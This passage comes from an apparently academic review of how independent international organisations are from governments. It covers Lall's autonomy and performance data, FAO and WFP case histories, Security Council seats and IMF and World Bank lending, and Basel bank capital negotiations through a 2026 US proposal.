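Newer datasets extend the coverage but use the same approach. The current release of the *International Authority* data, which Haftel helped to produce, runs to 2019 and corrects a coding error that affected some delegation scores. *The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder, 2021) also scores institutional design, but separately for each of seven policy functions.

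Heldt and Schmidtke (2017), in *Measuring the Empowerment of International Organizations*, object that formal tasks are only part of an organisation's power, since it also needs money and staff to carry them out. *International Authority* has an answer to at least the point about money. An organisation's spending is easy to measure, but it is a poor indicator of who decides how the money is spent.

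### Rules and practice in fifty-three organisations

Lall expected a gap between rules and practice on theoretical grounds. Before governments create an organisation, they want it to serve goals they share. Once it exists, unforeseen events give some of them reasons to use it for narrower national interests. No international authority will stop them from breaking the organisation's rules, and amending the rules usually takes a supermajority, so governments often work around the rules rather than change them. Because open breaches damage a government's reputation, formal independence should have some effect on practice, but a weak one. If interference by governments is the main cause of failure, organisations that are independent in practice should perform better. Scholars who blame failure on bureaucratic pathologies would predict the opposite.

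Lall measured performance using evaluations by five donor governments, published between 2008 and 2013. Britain and Australia each covered forty-one of the organisations in the study, the Netherlands thirty-one, Sweden twenty-three and Denmark seventeen. The British and Australian evaluators rated six qualities, including delivery of results, cost consciousness, and transparency and accountability. Lall combined each government's ratings into a single index, except for Denmark's, which was already one overall score. Together the evaluations covered fifty-three organisations: forty-six intergovernmental ones, five public-private partnerships and two non-governmental organisations in which states play a large part.

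The measure of actual independence, which Lall calls de facto policy autonomy, adds up six items, each scored from 0 to 1. Four come from a survey of the heads of all fifty-three organisations between September 2013 and January 2015. The survey covered whether permanent staff propose policies, whether they draft the budget, whether they prepare the governing body's agenda, and how that body typically decides. On this last item, majority voting counts as 1, supermajority voting as 0.5 and unanimity as 0. The other two are the share of contributions that comes from non-state donors and the share of income the organisation earns itself, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The measure of formal independence uses the same six items, but takes the answers from constitutions, treaties and rules of procedure.

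The correlation between formal and actual independence was 0.35. The two scores differed after rounding in almost four-fifths of the organisations, and in about 40% of those the difference was at least two points out of six. Lall reports that the correlation is not statistically significant at the 10% level. This is puzzling, because by the standard test a correlation this large among fifty-three cases would occur only about 1% of the time if the true correlation were zero. Rules probably have some connection with practice, but a correlation of 0.35 means that differences in formal independence account for only about 12% of the differences in actual independence.

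Lall then compared each measure with the performance ratings. The figures below give the change in rating associated with one more point of independence, after allowing for an organisation's age, its number of staff and whether it has offices outside its home country. Standard errors are in brackets. Each government uses its own rating scale, so the sizes of the figures are not comparable between rows.

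| Performance ratings | Organisations | One more point of actual independence | One more point of formal independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 41 | 1.07 (0.21) | 0.14 (0.17) |
| Australia | 41 | 1.21 (0.20) | 0.17 (0.21) |
| Netherlands | 31 | 0.56 (0.17) | −0.04 (0.18) |
| Sweden | 23 | 0.69 (0.16) | 0.03 (0.13) |
| Denmark | 17 | 0.16 (0.26) | 0.11 (0.12) |
| Average of all five, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 53 | 0.111 (0.032) | 0.018 (0.022) |

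Each additional point of actual independence is associated with a combined rating 0.111 higher, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.18. For formal independence, the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.06, so the data are consistent with no effect. When Lall broke the ratings into eighteen indicators, actual independence was positively associated with all of them, and significantly (at the 5% level) with sixteen. Actual independence and the control variables together account for only 22% of the variation in the combined rating.

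Lall proposes two things that may secure independence if written rules do not. The first is alliances with actors above and below the state, such as charities, companies and other international organisations. These allies can lobby governments at home, publicise the harm that interference causes, and supply money when governments withhold it. They will do so only if the cooperation is real, they share the organisation's goals, and they have enough resources. The second is technical complexity. Governments that cannot follow the details have to leave the drafting to the organisation's staff, and they may not see which countries stand to gain or lose from the policy. Expert organisations can also earn money by selling publications and advice.

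Both explanations, alliances and complexity, fit the data. Each additional point on a four-point index of alliances is associated with 0.20 to 0.24 more points of actual independence. Organisations whose staff conduct their own research, one measure of complexity, score 0.69 points higher than the others. On another measure, the share of senior managers with a relevant graduate qualification, an organisation where all of them have one would score 0.91 points higher than one where none do. Each additional point of formal independence is associated with only 0.12 more points of actual independence, and that estimate is not statistically significant.

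### Two food agencies with similar rules

Lall's index captures only part of what independence means. It records who drafts, who votes and who pays, but not whether an organisation has ever decided something that a powerful government opposed. *The independence of regulatory authorities*, a review of research on regulators, finds no agreed definition of independence, but requires that a body can both judge its own interests and values and act on them. An organisation whose staff write every proposal could score highly on Lall's index while avoiding anything its main funders might dislike. Detecting such avoidance requires case histories, and Lall provides two.

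The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which governments founded in 1945, and the World Food Programme (WFP), which the UN and the FAO set up in 1962, look similar. Both have nearly every state as a member, a mandate to reduce hunger, around 4,000 staff, and an executive body that seats about a quarter of the members at a time. Yet in the combined British and Australian ratings of fifty organisations, the WFP had the eighth-highest average and the FAO the fifth-lowest, a difference that staff size cannot explain.

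Lall describes the two agencies in enough detail to score them item by item. The totals are approximate and may differ from those in the dataset, which are based on survey answers and rescaled income shares.

| Item | FAO rules | FAO practice | WFP rules | WFP practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff propose policies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Staff draft the budget | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Staff prepare the agenda | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
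| Majority voting | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Contributions from non-state donors | 0 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Income the agency earns itself | 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Total | 5 | 0.15 | 5 or 6 | 3.20 |

The WFP's voting rule is hard to classify because its board must seek unanimity but votes by majority if it cannot reach it. Under either classification, the two agencies have similar formal scores, but their scores in practice differ by about three points. At 0.111 per point, that difference corresponds to about a third of the combined rating scale.

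The FAO's constitution requires its director-general to propose policies, draft the budget and set the agenda. In practice, committees of government delegates do most of this, and governing bodies decide almost everything by consensus, even where the constitution calls for a vote. One senior official told Lall, "the rules say one thing, but member states do something else". In the organisation's early decades, the United States and other food exporters used this influence to protect their sales. They blocked a 1946 plan for a World Food Board that would have held emergency reserves, because they feared it would lower prices. In 1954 they secured guidelines that barred food aid from displacing commercial imports. After decolonisation, newer members demanded more food aid and more work in the field. From 1980 rich countries responded by delaying, cutting or withholding contributions, and occasionally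 by threatening to leave.

WFP staff, by contrast, prepare almost every report and project proposal that reaches the executive board, and governments mostly approve them. During the Cold War the agency ran projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam, all Soviet allies, although the United States, historically its largest donor, objected informally. Acting against the known wishes of a powerful government is much better evidence of independence than a high score on an index. More recently the agency has moved away from shipping food from donor countries, even though this gives them an outlet for their surpluses. It now buys more than three-quarters of its food in or near the countries it serves. Lall also cites statistical studies in which the WFP's aid followed the needs of recipients and had little connection with donors' political interests.

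Lall traces the difference to expertise and allies. More than half of the WFP's senior managers had a graduate qualification in engineering or business administration, which suits an agency that moves food around the world. At the FAO, only the director-general had a graduate qualification in agricultural science or public health. The WFP works with about 1,250 non-governmental organisations, all of which help to distribute food. Its partners spent eighty-two times as much as the WFP did, while the FAO's partners spent seven times as much as the FAO. Of the FAO's partnerships, 58% existed in name only. A WFP official said lobbying by charities such as CARE and Save the Children helped end American opposition to local purchases.

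The dates fit this account less well for the Cold War projects. The WFP had 170 non-governmental partners in 1988 and 1,120 ten years later, so most of its alliances came after it had resisted the United States over Cuba and Vietnam. Lall notes in passing that in most of those earlier cases the United States let the projects through the board because it expected to lose a majority vote. If so, a written rule protected the agency even though the board never used it. *International Authority* makes the general point that a majority rule can shape the outcome even when members decide by consensus, because a government that expects to lose has little to gain from forcing a vote. Lall's index scores consensus as zero, so it does not capture this effect.

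This weakens the conclusion that design matters little, but it does not show that design matters a great deal. The FAO's constitution also provides for majority voting, yet its members still work by consensus. A voting rule seems to protect a body only if the other members are willing to use it against a powerful government.

The two agencies' results are also less comparable than their ratings suggest. Administration has accounted for about 7% of the WFP's spending and about a fifth of the FAO's, but an agency that buys and ships huge quantities of food will almost inevitably have a low administrative share. Lall also treats the barely changed number of undernourished people as evidence of poor performance by the FAO, although harvests, wars and national policies affect that number too.

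### Which way the causation runs

Donors may leave an organisation alone because it performs well. Lall surveyed the organisations after the donors had published most of their ratings, so the timing of the data does not rule this out. The data also do not follow the same organisations over time, so they do not show whether independence came before or after good performance.

Lall's main response to the problem of reverse causation is to use instrumental variables. The technique relies on a third factor that affects independence but can influence performance only through independence. If performance still varies with the part of independence that this factor predicts, reverse causation cannot fully explain the link. Lall chose technical complexity as the factor rather than alliances, because partners can improve an organisation's results directly. Both measures of complexity predicted independence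 strongly enough to pass the usual test, with F-statistics of 12.33 and 14.48 against a threshold of 10, and independence was still linked to performance.

But complexity probably has the same defect as alliances. Well-qualified managers should improve an organisation's work whether or not governments interfere, and research by an organisation's own staff may be a form of independence more than a cause of it. Lall acknowledges that nobody can verify the assumption and advises caution with these results. They make it less likely that independence and performance are linked only because performance affects independence, but they don't show how strongly independence affects performance.

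Donors' approval could also explain both findings, because a government that likes what an organisation does will probably leave it alone and rate it highly, even if the organisation's independence contributes nothing to its results. Lall tried to rule out national bias by comparing the five sets of ratings. The average correlation between each set and the others was 0.49, so the donors broadly agreed about which organisations did well. Lall also compared the ratings with surveys by the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network, which cover governments and other groups in developing countries. The average correlation with these surveys was 0.44, and three of the five correlations were significant.

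Agreement among Britain, Australia, Sweden, the Netherlands and Denmark rules out one country's preferences as the explanation for the ratings, but hardly those shared by wealthy Western donors. The comparison with developing countries is less reassuring because all five governments used the same network's surveys in preparing their ratings, so some agreement was built in. But the British and Australian evaluators checked opinions against quantitative data, and their ratings show the strongest link with independence, which counts in Lall's favour.

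For regulatory bodies, the choice of organisations matters more than either statistical problem. Over three-quarters of the fifty-three work in economic development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or public health. The main results held when Lall controlled for these five fields, for inequality of power among members and for how similarly members vote at the UN. They also held without the partnerships and non-governmental organisations, and without outlying cases. But if the sample contains few or no bodies that set rules for banks or accountants, no control can show what the pattern would be among them.

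Some of Lall's explanation should carry over to regulation, especially the part about complexity. Few foreign ministries can follow an argument about how to value a bank's assets, so the experts who can will do most of the drafting. On Lall's account, though, complexity protects a body's independence partly because governments cannot tell whom a policy will hurt. That protection weakens once a bank or an industry explains to its government what a standard would cost, as the theory of distributive conflict predicts.

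Alliances are a riskier source of independence for a regulator than for an aid agency. A charity that distributes food has much the same aim as the WFP, but the richest and best-informed potential allies of an accounting or banking body are often the firms that have to follow its rules. Lall's index counts money from non-state donors as a gain in independence, which is accurate for independence from governments. The IFRS Foundation would score higher for its money from companies and audit firms, regardless of how much influence that money gave them.

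## Natural experiments on great-power influence at the IMF and World Bank

Governments may leave an organisation alone because it already does what they want, and Lall's comparisons could not fully distinguish this from independence. Elections to the United Nations Security Council are close to a natural experiment, and they allow a direct check on one of the institutions that Eurasia Group considered to be above politics.

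### How a Security Council seat works as an experiment

The Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise military action. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members and can veto its decisions. The UN General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms, and they cannot run for re-election immediately. A resolution needs nine votes, so even when all five permanent members agree, they need the votes of at least four elected members.

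A poor country that wins a seat has a vote that matters to Washington for two years, while the seat itself does nothing to its debts or export earnings. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used this to study foreign aid. In simplified form, they estimated

ln(aid) = *b* × seat + country effect + year effect + other controls,

where "seat" is 1 in the years a country serves and 0 in all others. The country effect absorbs anything that keeps a country's aid permanently high, such as deep poverty or an old alliance. The year effect absorbs changes common to all countries. What remains, *b*, measures how far a country's aid departs from its usual level while it serves, and e^*b* − 1 converts it to a percentage.

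### Aid from the United States and the UN

Kuziemko and Werker's data cover US aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN aid from 1960 to 2001 to developing countries other than China. A Security Council seat was associated with a 59% rise in US aid (*b* = 0.466, standard error 0.239), with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 155%. The estimate for UN aid was an 8% rise, with an interval from −9% to 28%, so this estimate alone is not evidence of an effect.

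The case for vote buying rests more on when the extra money arrived. Countries campaign for seats on the UN Security Council years ahead, so they cannot arrange to serve during a crisis. Kuziemko and Werker ranked the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. Members received no extra US aid in the third of years with the least coverage, but about 170% more US aid and 53% more UN aid in the third with the most.

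The 170% estimate depends heavily on how years without aid are treated. Kuziemko and Werker entered those years as $1 so that they could take logarithms, which meant that a country going from nothing to $13,000 counted as a 13,000-fold increase. When they dropped those years, the rise in busy years fell to about 40%, and members in quiet years received about 41% less than usual. Dropping them also removes any country that received aid only because it had a seat, so 40% may be too low. Members received more aid in busy years under both methods, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

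Among the UN agencies, only the children's fund UNICEF showed a clear effect, giving 63% more aid in important years. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American. The World Food Programme, which resisted American objections in Lall's account, showed no clear effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. Donors earmark some of their contributions to UN agencies, so the extra UNICEF money may have been American. Kuziemko and Werker caution against concluding that the United States was spending other donors' funds.

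### IMF programmes and World Bank projects

Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008), in *Global Horse Trading*, asked whether Council members also find it easier to borrow from the IMF. At the time, the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom held nearly 40% of the Fund's votes. These five governments have reasons to reward a Council member through the Fund instead of their own aid budgets. The Fund pays its loans in instalments, so the Executive Board can stop paying a government that votes against the five's wishes. Other members share the cost, and voters at home are less likely to notice the deal.

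Across 197 countries between 1951 and 2004, governments took part in IMF programmes in 34% of the years they spent on the UN Security Council and 28% of other years. The gap exceeded ten percentage points among lower-income countries. Comparing each country only with itself over time reduced the overall gap from 6 points to 4.2, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 8. Dreher and colleagues tried up to 175 combinations of control variables, and the estimate was positive and significant at the 10% level every time. Council members' loans were no larger than other countries'.

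The timing is less persuasive for the IMF than for US aid:

| Year | Kuziemko and Werker: US aid compared with the country's usual level | Dreher and colleagues: share of countries in an IMF programme |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the election | −4% | 33% |
| Year of the election | +52% | 32% |
| First year of the term | +55% | 35% |
| Second year of the term | +104% | 34% |
| First year after the term | +22% | 30% |
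| Second year after the term | +16% | 28% |

US aid jumped once a country had won election to the seat. IMF participation was already at 33% the year before the term and rose by only a point or two when it began, which could easily be chance. Programmes often run for several years, so some of those in force during a term must have started before it. The fall in participation after members leave is clearer and harder to explain without the seat.

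Dreher and colleagues also found that the effect on IMF participation was no larger in newsworthy years. They suggest that the large shareholders want every elected member to owe them a favour in case an important vote comes up. This is plausible, but the IMF results still lack the pattern that made the aid results convincing.

The World Bank, which lends for development, shows a similar pattern. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) studied 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that Council members received more projects but not larger loans. The Bank may have more worthwhile proposals than it can fund, so an extra project need not violate its criteria. But Kilby (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that projects turn out worse when the borrower held a Council seat and was also in financial difficulty. If so, at least some of these decisions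 lowered the quality of the Bank's work.

### Softer conditions

IMF loans come with conditions, such as a limit on the budget deficit, so a country could be rewarded with fewer of them. In *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2013) used the Fund's records to examine up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Council members faced an average of 6.6 conditions, compared with 8.3 for other countries. After allowing for differences between countries, they estimated that Council membership reduced the number of conditions by about two and a half, or 30%.

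They give a 95% interval of 2.7 to 3.1 fewer conditions for their fullest model. That is very narrow for a sample of this size and excludes their headline figure, so the real uncertainty must be larger. The reduction was most consistent in loans to the poorest countries. For the Fund's ordinary loans, it was no longer statistically significant in the smaller sample with complete data. Members' programmes covered nearly as many policy areas as other countries' (9.3 against 10.2), and the difference could be due to chance.

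The two main illustrations are weaker evidence than the statistics. Kenya served on the UN Security Council in 1997 and 1998 and voted with the United States, Britain and France on 126 of 127 resolutions. Its IMF programme averaged two conditions a quarter, compared with 3.75 to 5.25 in three other Kenyan programmes. But the programme started in March 1996, seven months before Kenya won its seat, so the Fund had agreed the initial terms before anyone could be sure of Kenya's vote.

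Zimbabwe was negotiating an IMF loan in 1992 when, according to a journalist's account, it faced a threat of extra conditions unless it supported two resolutions against Iraq. It voted for both. The IMF required only two policy changes before the first payment, compared with about eight in a typical programme. John Bolton, then the State Department official responsible for international organisations, told Dreher and colleagues that the United States had applied political pressure, but said he did not recall it using the IMF to do so.

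Members can receive softer terms even if nobody threatens the Fund. Its staff draft the conditions knowing that the Executive Board must approve the loan, and they may ask for less because they expect the largest shareholders to want less. The rule that forbids governments to influence the staff would not prevent this, because no government would have contacted them.

### Whether seats are as good as random

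Kuziemko and Werker write that service on the Council is "by no means random". Large countries such as Brazil and India serve often, while many small ones wait decades. Comparing each country with itself over time avoids bias from these differences. The results would be biased only if countries tended to win seats just as their need for money, or their relations with the large shareholders, were changing for other reasons.

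Dreher and colleagues found little sign that economic need, including debt, reserves, growth and past IMF borrowing, predicts which countries win election. Contributions to peacekeeping and to the UN budget raise a country's chances, and previous service also affects them. Regional groups usually agree on their candidates in advance, so about a fifth of elections are contested. African countries have the strongest custom of taking turns, which makes the design most reliable for Africa. African members took part in IMF programmes more often than African non-members.

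*Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) weakens the assumption somewhat, with evidence that states which give more aid are more likely to win seats. Donor governments are probably less likely to need IMF loans, though, so this pattern would tend to make the effect of a seat on lending look smaller than it is. A bigger concern is that governments may have run for the Council when they were already moving closer to the West, in which case they might have received better loan terms anyway. Departures help address this because the term limit removes friendly and unfriendly members alike, and both aid and IMF participation fell after countries left.

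The design also cannot show who initiated the loan. The United States may encourage the IMF to lend, or a government may apply because it knows that its seat improves its chances. The seat affects lending in both cases, but only the first would involve an attempt to buy a vote.

### What later studies add

Holding a seat only gives a government the opportunity to trade its vote, so Dreher, Lang and colleagues collected the votes that members cast between 1960 and 2015. US allies that voted with the United States received more bilateral aid. Less closely allied countries that did so received IMF loans, and members that voted against the United States received neither. This fits the idea that the Fund provides political cover, since open payments to an unfriendly government would be harder to defend at home. A weakness of this approach is that governments choose their votes. A government that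 is repairing its relations with Washington may vote with it and receive a loan without exchanging one for the other.

Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, included Council seats as a control variable in a study of 159 countries from 1974 to 2014. They estimated that a seat in the previous year raised the chance of a new IMF programme by 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 3.0. This result does not necessarily contradict Dreher and colleagues, who found a significant effect only in the first year of a term. Because Copelovitch and Powers used the previous year's seat, their estimate covers the second year of a term and the year after it, and they counted the first year among the years without a seat.

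Their other results agree better with the earlier work. Loan size was again unrelated to holding a seat. Programmes for countries with a seat had fewer conditions, by 8.7 on a weighted count, with an interval from 1.2 to 16.2. Because these figures come from a different dataset, softer conditions are the better supported of the two main IMF findings.

### Stone's account of informal control

Stone's *Controlling institutions* argues that formal rules apply in ordinary times and that leading states use informal power when the stakes are high. That could explain the effects above, which are puzzling if the IMF simply follows its written rules or if the United States runs it from day to day. In routine cases, the United States leaves decisions to the staff and the Board. Stone wrote in an earlier article, quoted by Copelovitch and Powers, that the United States "may intervene and assume temporary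 control" when urgent strategic aims outweigh its interest in the Fund's long-term goals.

The United States has reasons not to override IMF staff too often. Stone points out that constitutional barriers generally prevent it from responding to foreign financial crises with the speed or resources of the IMF, so its power depends partly on a functioning Fund. If it overrode the staff in every case, other members would have less reason to pay for the institution or accept its judgements. The book's IMF cases include Mexico, Russia, Korea, Indonesia and Argentina, where a programme could matter a great deal to the United States.

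The seat studies only partly support this account. Bilateral aid rose mainly when the Council was in the news and the stakes were higher. IMF participation showed no such pattern, although there are so few Council members that the studies could have missed a real difference. A small, steady preference for Council members looks more like a standing arrangement among the large shareholders than like one government stepping in during emergencies.

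Copelovitch and Powers dispute how much of the influence is American. A country whose UN votes were one standard deviation further from those of the United States was 3.4 percentage points less likely to start an IMF programme. The same distance from the average of the five largest shareholders reduced the chance by 4.5 percentage points. These estimates are too close to show whether the influence comes from the United States alone or from the five together. But when Copelovitch and Powers measured political closeness by shared treaties and memberships of international organisations, being close to the United States was sometimes a disadvantage. They conclude that the United States gets its way mainly when the other large shareholders share its interests. On this reading, the IMF is more independent of the United States alone than Stone suggests, but has little independence from the five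 together.

Copelovitch and Powers also disagree with Stone about the effect of outside options. The United States can rescue a country itself, for example through a loan between central banks, and Stone treats this as a source of leverage over the Fund. Copelovitch and Powers reply that other members often object to Fund lending until the United States has used its own money, so its alternatives can limit what it gets from the Fund.

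### How much political influence the studies capture

The estimated effect on total IMF lending is small. Dreher and colleagues' data include 462 years of Council membership, so a 4.2-percentage-point increase in the chance of being under an IMF programme amounts to about 19 extra country-years, or about 1% of the roughly 2,065 under programmes in the whole period. Other factors explain most lending, and Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that economic need guides it. This evidence alone would not contradict Eurasia Group's word "largely".

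But the method detects only favours that a country gains or loses with a seat. If the Fund had been lenient towards a strategic ally in every year since 1951, the country effect would absorb all of that leniency and the estimate would be zero. The 1% is therefore closer to a minimum for political influence than to a measure of all of it. It is enough to show that the Fund is not fully independent of its largest shareholders, even in uneventful years.

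Lending also differs from writing rules. The IMF can drop a condition for one borrower without altering anyone else's terms, so a loan is a convenient and fairly discreet way to do a government a favour. A bank capital standard has a single text for every country, so rewriting it to reward one government affects all the others, and a standard-setter has no money to hand out. Governments that want a different text have to persuade or pressure the others, as the United States did over shipping emissions. Studies based on Council seats do not test that kind of conflict.

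These studies are more informative about how regulators apply existing rules. A regulator that inspects countries, grants exemptions or judges compliance makes decisions about one government at a time, much as the IMF does. Its staff may treat a country leniently because it matters to the largest members, without any change to the published standard.

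## Case histories from banking and accounting standards

A bank capital standard has one text for every country, so governments either fight over that text or accept it and change it later in national law. The Basel Committee and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) have faced both kinds of conflict. The kind they face depends largely on how much less useful a standard becomes when one country alters it.

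### How the Basel Committee makes a standard

On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, before the New York banking day was over. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks but did not receive the dollars they were due in return. At the end of that year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, founded the Basel Committee. By its own account, the committee first met in February 1975. That year its members divided responsibility for supervising banks' foreign branches between home and host countries. This was close to a pure coordination problem, because supervisors mainly wanted to make sure that someone supervised each branch and cared less about which country did it.

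The Basel Committee's 45 members are all central banks or bank supervisors. Working groups of national specialists do the technical work and support permanent groups of senior staff. The full committee, which generally meets three times a year, decides by consensus. Its charter requires it to consult the public on every draft standard, normally for 90 days. For major decisions, it also seeks endorsement from the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee it. Finance ministers have no formal part in any of these steps.

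The next step is national adoption, which the committee cannot compel. Its standards are minimums, so members may set stricter rules. If a member cannot avoid departing from the text, it should keep its rules as close to equivalent as possible. Members also commit to promoting global financial stability "and not solely national interests".

Since 2012, teams from other Basel Committee members have compared each jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text and published grades. According to ORF America's *Basel Committee at 50*, some jurisdictions complained that the reviews were too mechanical. The reviewers also found that parts of the standards were ambiguous. In December 2014 they judged the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, partly because it exempted many derivatives trades from a capital charge. The review made other countries aware of the exemption,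 but the EU kept it.

### The Financial Stability Board and the G20

The Basel Committee is a member of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), as are the IASB and the bodies that set standards for insurers and securities markets. The FSB looks for gaps between their rules and coordinates their work, but does not write bank capital standards itself. The standard-setters report to the FSB under its charter, but keep their independence and existing reporting lines. The FSB reports to the G20.

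Political leaders influence international regulators by making requests and setting deadlines. At Pittsburgh in September 2009, the G20's leaders called for stronger capital rules by the end of 2010, and the Basel Committee published them in December 2010. The leaders chose the subject and the date but left most of the numbers to the regulators. Politics therefore affected the process before the experts began their work, as well as after they finished it.

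The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts both bodies, writes that ultimate political responsibility for financial rules remains "where it belongs: with domestic policymakers".

### Two readings of the 1988 accord

In July 1988 the Basel Committee agreed on its first capital standard, which required internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Most company loans counted at full value, home mortgages at half, and loans to the governments of rich countries at zero. A bank with $100 million in each category therefore had $150 million of risk-weighted assets and needed $12 million of capital.

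A common minimum capital requirement costs some banks more than others. Suppose shareholders expect a return of 12% and depositors 6%. A bank that finances 3% of its lending with capital pays an average of 6.18% for its money, and one that finances 8% this way pays 6.48%. Shareholders may accept a lower return from a safer bank, which would narrow the gap. But even a small difference matters in lending to large companies, where margins are thin. In the 1980s, Japanese banks operated with relatively little capital and won more than a third of international lending.

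The political scientist Ethan Kapstein read the accord as a joint response to systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. The Latin American debt crisis of 1982 had persuaded supervisors that large banks held too little capital. But a supervisor that raised requirements alone would put its own banks at a disadvantage, so each had a reason to wait for the others. This is the cheating game, and a common minimum was a way to solve it. Kapstein also thought it mattered what supervisors had come to believe about banking risk, which fits theories of expert consensus.

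Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argued that the Basel accord offered no joint gains. In their account, American politicians proposed international rules to solve a problem at home and sought to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. Other countries agreed only after the United States had used its power in financial markets to remove the option of carrying on as before.

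In 1983 the US Congress approved more money for the IMF, which many voters saw as a rescue for careless banks. In return, it told American regulators to strengthen bank capital and to press other countries to do the same. Talks in Basel moved slowly until January 1987, when American and British regulators announced a joint standard of their own. They could have applied it to foreign banks in New York and London, so Japan had much more to lose by refusing to cooperate. Japanese regulators reached an agreement with them later that year, and the Basel Committee published a draft in December.

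Kapstein also treated the Anglo-American deal as important, so the two readings differ more over its purpose than over the events. Britain's part is hard to explain with a theory about American politicians and Japanese banks, because London profited from hosting foreign banks. British regulators may simply have wanted safer banks without losing that business.

The results give less support to Oatley and Nabors. Japan won the right to count 45% of its banks' unrealised gains on shares as capital, which was a valuable concession while the Tokyo market was rising. The economist John Wagster later studied bank share prices during the events that led to the accord and found that shareholders in Japanese banks had gained. The accord became a serious constraint on those banks after Tokyo share prices began to collapse in 1990, a fall that American negotiators could hardly have planned. Many countries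 outside the committee also adopted the standard, although some may have done so to reassure foreign lenders.

Oatley and Nabors are probably right about how the United States got the agreement that made the Basel Committee's reputation, but they go too far in denying any joint gain. Supervisors devised a formula that many countries found useful. The agreement still came out of a distributive conflict, in which Congress and the threat to foreign banks brought about a deal that the supervisors had not managed alone.

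### Agreement in Basel, contest at home

The first Basel accord's simple risk weights encouraged banks to hold the riskiest assets in each category. Under Basel II, which the committee negotiated between 1999 and 2004, large banks could use their own models to estimate risk instead. A bank whose models produced lower estimates would need less capital, so banks had a financial stake in every detail of the rules. Lall (2014) describes intense battles over Basel II and its successor among large international banks, smaller regional lenders and banks from emerging markets.

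Some of this conflict reached the committee before it had agreed on a text. In 2001 Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, said the draft was unacceptable because it would make loans to small and medium-sized companies more expensive. The committee reduced the capital requirement for such loans the following year. German regulators sat on the committee, though Schröder did not, and because it decided by consensus, their objection was enough to delay an agreement.

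In the United States, the main fight over Basel II began after the agreement. A 2005 trial suggested that the new rules would reduce participating banks' minimum capital by 15.5% overall, and by 26% at the median bank. Small banks feared that their largest competitors would gain an advantage, while some members of Congress and officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) worried that the banks would be less safe. US regulators finished their rule in December 2007, after the financial crisis had started. They required only the largest banks to follow it and kept a separate limit on borrowing that did not depend on models. Jeric's *Managing risks, preventing crises* quotes Mario Draghi, then chair of the FSB's predecessor, calling the shortcomings of Basel II "one of the major factors of the crisis".

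Basel III raised the minimum for common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, and added a buffer of 2.5%. The committee completed the package in December 2017 with an output floor, which prevents a bank from using its own models to reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. American negotiators had wanted a high floor, while several European governments had wanted a low one or none, and their disagreement delayed the package by almost a year.

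During that delay, Patrick McHenry, a senior Republican in Congress, told the Federal Reserve to stop negotiating international rules until President Trump had appointed new officials. The Federal Reserve kept negotiating, which is good evidence of independence from a legislator but weaker evidence of independence from the administration, because Trump's first appointee had taken charge of bank supervision by the time the committee reached agreement.

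Regulators usually agree among themselves first, with few outsiders following closely, and then legislators and banks contest the result at home. Banks lobby during the international negotiations too, but they have better opportunities at the national stage. National agencies must publish a proposal and invite comments, often with an estimate of its cost, and elected politicians can call regulators to hearings. A bank also needs to persuade only one government instead of 28 jurisdictions. In practice, parliaments have had some power over the result, although critics of the committee's democratic standing object that legislators see the text too late.

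A delay in one country can cause delays in others. The Basel Committee wanted its 2017 rules in force by January 2022, but moved the date to 2023 because of the pandemic. The European Union applied most of them from 2025 but put off the trading rules until 2027, and Britain postponed its version of the rules to the same year. Both cited uncertainty about what the United States would do.

### The American proposal of March 2026

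In July 2023 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, proposed a version of the 2017 rules that would have raised capital requirements for the biggest banks by 19%. Banks fought it with television advertisements as well as comment letters. Barr then offered a plan with a 9% increase, according to Banking Dive, but never completed it. After the 2024 election he gave up the supervision post but remained a governor. Trump gave the job to Michelle Bowman, another governor, who had voted against the 2023 proposal.

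The Federal Reserve and two other agencies published a new package of capital proposals on 19 March 2026, summarised in *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (Federal Reserve, 2026). In a staff memo to the Board, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026) estimated that the Basel III part would raise the largest banks' common equity requirements by 1.4%, while a lower surcharge on banks whose failure would threaten the whole system would reduce them by 3.8%. With changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests included, requirements would fall by 4.8% overall.

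Barr cast the only vote against. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he counted more than 20 material departures from Basel III that would weaken it, and warned of a "race to the bottom" if other countries followed. In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), Bowman called the deviations modest and argued that the most significant one makes American rules stricter. The table lists the main departures they and the staff discussed.

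| Subject | Basel text | American proposal | Effect on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading risk measured by banks' own models | Output floor limits the reduction | No floor, and the standard formula sets a maximum | Lower |
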